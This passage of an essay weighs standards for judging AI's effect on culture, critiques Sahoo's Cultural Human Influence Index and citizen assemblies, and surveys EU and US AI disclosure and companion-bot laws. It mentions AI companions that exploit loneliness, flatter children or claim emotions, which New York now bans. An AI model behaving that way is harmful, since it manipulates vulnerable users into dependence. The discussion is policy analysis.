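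*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that informed preferences work as a guide when people are only learning more about what they wanted all along. They don't settle what to do when a person's values really change. A woman who knows everything about AI funerals might hate the idea at 30 and want one at 60. Neither answer comes from ignorance, so more information won't decide between them.

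An experiment could at least test whether people approve of a way of life only because they are used to it. Half of a group of volunteers would live with AI companions for a year and half without, and then they would swap. If 80% of each half preferred whatever they had done most recently, we would learn little from their approval about either way of life. If 80% of both halves preferred living with companions, or 80% of both preferred living without them, habit couldn't explain the preference. A year is short compared with a childhood, so we would learn more about adults who adopt companions than about people who grow up with them.

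A different kind of standard is whether the residents could still change their culture if they wanted to. This standard leaves open what a good life is. It depends on such things as whether anybody in town still knows how to conduct a funeral, whether a family that wanted an old-fashioned one could find enough people to sing, and whether the company would take any notice if the town council objected. Kulveit and colleagues use this standard when they say that relative disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself but would leave people far less able to steer their culture. They also suggest that people might one day need an AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

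This standard is fairly easy to check, since the town could hold a few funerals without the AI and see how they went. The standard's weakness is that people can have the power to change something and never want to use it, so the residents might keep all their rights and skills and still be in the same position as the fox.

All four standards can be tried on changes that people made without machines:

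| Standard | The AI town | Foot-binding | Acceptance of interracial marriage, 1958–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present satisfaction | Passes | Probably passes, if one asks the mothers | Fails in 1958, passes in 2021 |
| Objective welfare | Depends on what is on the list | Fails | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Depends on what residents say once they know how the companions work | Probably fails | Probably passes |
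| Power to revise | Fails if only the company can run a funeral | Passes for families acting together, fails for the girls | Passes |

Judging a culture by whether its present members are satisfied always favors the views of whoever lives after a change, so this test can't condemn anything that lasts. Judging it by whether people have the power to revise it is too lenient on foot-binding, because families had the power to end the practice for about a thousand years before they used it. The test must also require that people can use this power together, as the families did with their joint pledges.

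By the standard of objective welfare, several changes that had nothing to do with AI would count as bad, including the growth of slavery in early farming societies, and that seems right. None of the four standards depends on who or what created a culture, so Hanson can't fairly accuse someone who applies them evenly of prejudice against machines. Carlsmith's reply to Hanson about the Greeks relies on the standard of reflective endorsement.

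Objective welfare and power to revise are the most useful tests against concealment, because neither relies mainly on people's own reports that they are content. Together with reflective endorsement, they also make the claim about capture testable. If the residents were healthy, had friends within reach, still approved after learning how the companions worked, and could run a funeral by themselves, anyone who still called them captured would need to explain what they had lost.

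### An index of human involvement

Sahoo proposes to watch for capture with a number, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to things humans made. Selection is the share of decisions about what to show people that a human meaningfully oversees, weighted by each channel's reach. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with each other rather than with an AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture in the same place.

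Here is an invented country with equal weights of 0.25:

| Score | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Selection | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Participation | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Diversity | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Index** | **0.70** | **0.60** |

In the first year, for example, the calculation is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.70. Under the proposal, regulators would have to investigate whenever any one score fell by more than a set amount within 12 months, and the companies involved would carry the burden of proof. If the limit were 15 percentage points, only the fall in production would trigger a review.

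The index depends heavily on the weights. If the country gave diversity a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the index would still start at 0.70 but would fall only to 0.66. *Memetic Capture* lets the citizens of each jurisdiction choose the weights, which is reasonable, but two countries with the same index may then have little in common.

A larger limitation is that the index measures how much people are involved in culture, not whether their involvement is good for them. If a woman who is housebound by illness sees other people for two hours a week and then adds eight hours a week with an AI companion, her participation score drops from 1 to 0.2, even though she has lost no human company and may be much happier. The harmful practice of foot-binding would have scored perfectly on production, selection and participation, because people did all of it.

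The diversity score also doesn't register which categories are common and which are rare. It divides the Shannon entropy of AI-made culture, a measure of how evenly things are spread across categories, by that of human culture, with a maximum of 1. If 70% of a town's human-made songs are in Welsh and 30% in English, while 30% of the AI's songs are in Welsh and 70% in English, the two entropies are identical, so the town gets a perfect score even though the AI sidelines Welsh, its main language. The score also stays high if human culture narrows along with the AI's, and Sahoo accepts that the baseline would then need adjusting.

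Companies would also start adjusting their behavior to score well on the index. A platform might pay staff to override enough of the software's recommendations to count as human oversight. If regulators used a language model to judge how varied the AI's songs were, that model could miss the same things the songwriting model had failed to learn.

Even so, the index would be useful for a narrower purpose. A fall would show that culture depends less on people than it did, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence is part of what has protected them. A country could then look at health, friendship and informed opinion to find out whether anyone was worse off. Another advantage is that residents can't raise the index just by being content.

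### Assemblies and diversity floors

Sahoo would give much of the power over cultural AI to permanent citizen assemblies. A lottery would choose the members, with places reserved for different cultural communities, ages, regions and income groups, and independent advisers would explain the technology. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions, subject to review by the courts. An assembly could decide that AI companions must not exploit loneliness to keep people talking, or that they must refer dependent users to a person. Different communities may have different worries, such as emotional dependence or the loss of advice from grandparents.

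But members of an assembly belong to the culture they are judging. If concealment is as strong as the paper says, they won't see the problem either. *Memetic Capture* proposes that they decide early, with a ban on each new kind of cultural AI until an assembly approves it. This helps with concealment but makes ignorance worse, because nobody yet knows what it is like to live with the AI. In Hanson's example, the public pictured nuclear energy vividly and rejected it, and an assembly might do the same with a new AI. Assemblies would also work in 18-month cycles, so a useful tool might wait a long time for approval.

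The paper briefly proves that a new class of AI can't disempower anyone culturally during the review, but this is true only because no one would be allowed to use it then. Sahoo describes the formal results as a proof of concept and leaves testing to future work. The paper also acknowledges that organised groups could take over an assembly and that many countries lack the means to run one.

A diversity floor would require AI systems to keep their diversity score above a minimum. There is decent evidence for the problem it addresses, which is that people who take suggestions from the same model tend to produce similar work. A floor could keep an assistant from offering every mourner the same opening line. But a company could meet it with variety that means little to anyone, as the Welsh example suggests, and a floor on AI output does nothing to keep people singing. The paper addresses that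 with a separate proposal to send part of the licensing revenue from AI-made culture to human creators.

### Labels and reminders

Governments have gone furthest with disclosure, which requires much less of companies. In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) explains that providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks.

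Readers and viewers may not see a label. Businesses that use AI have to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that the duty to disclose text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* reports that art, satire and fiction may disclose AI use in a way that doesn't spoil the work, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In the imagined town, a funeral song would carry a software-readable mark that mourners couldn't see. The family might get a visible notice only if the service imitated the dead person's voice or face.

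American states have concentrated on AI companions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. Since November 2025, New York has required companions to tell users at the start that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them at least every three hours if the conversation continues, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds safety procedures for users who mention suicide and extra safeguards for users the company knows are minors. It excludes customer service bots and many voice assistants, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

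The experiments covered earlier suggest that telling people a machine is involved can change how they feel about a text but doesn't cancel the machine's influence on them. Readers thought less of a message of sympathy when they learned that a machine had written it. A label on the AI eulogy could therefore change how the mourners felt about it, and would give them some of the information that reflective endorsement requires. But warnings about a biased autocomplete didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions.

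For AI companions, the notice mostly repeats what users already know. Presumably few of the people in the Elon poll who considered their AI a friend thought it was human. Someone who talks to her companion for an hour every evening will see New York's opening notice each time but never reach the three-hour reminder. These laws usefully protect people from deception, but people can still adapt to a companion they know is an AI.

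The European marks may be more useful to researchers than to readers. If most of them survive copying and editing, researchers could use them to measure how much of what people read and hear comes from machines, which is the figure needed to calculate the production score.

New York has since gone beyond disclosure. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that a law signed on 28 October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion talks with anyone under 18. From 1 January 2027, a companion may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. This comes closer to the problem of adaptive preferences, because it regulates how a child comes to want a companion's company. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that designers are responsible for both the interactions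 in which people form preferences and the results. The law's wording may prove difficult, though, because, as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, it isn't clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a tutor that tells a child her essay is good could be flattering her or assessing it accurately.

### Could the remedies freeze culture?

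Rules that protect a culture can also stop it from changing. Sahoo acknowledges that asking what a community values may freeze an identity that its members are still arguing about. If the assembly reserves seats for a religious community, the people who take them may defend the funeral their grandparents knew, while younger members who want something else have no seat of their own. The proposed remedy is to renew the decisions regularly.

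Renewal would probably not be enough. Suppose Muncie had held such an assembly in 1924 to decide what some new talking machine should teach children. Many mothers then wanted their children to be loyal to the church and strictly obedient, so the machine would probably have taught both. With a review every 18 months, the town would have had 36 chances to change its mind by 1978. But more and more of the assembly's members would have grown up with the machine, so the self-concealment problem would have affected the reviews too. Mothers' actual shift towards valuing independence might have come later or not at all, and each assembly could have approved the result in good faith.

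Conversely, if a community decided, after a fair process, that it wanted AI to write its songs and run its funerals, its index would fall. Sahoo thinks a government must respect that choice while keeping the means to change course later, and says this tension has no clean solution.

Still, some rules restrict the future much less than others. A law requiring a human celebrant at every funeral would fix the custom in place, and people who preferred the AI's version would have good reason to resent it. The town could instead pay a few people to learn how to conduct a funeral, and keep the old songs where anyone can find them. That would cost a little every year, perhaps for a service nobody used, but a daughter who didn't want the AI at her father's funeral would have someone to call.
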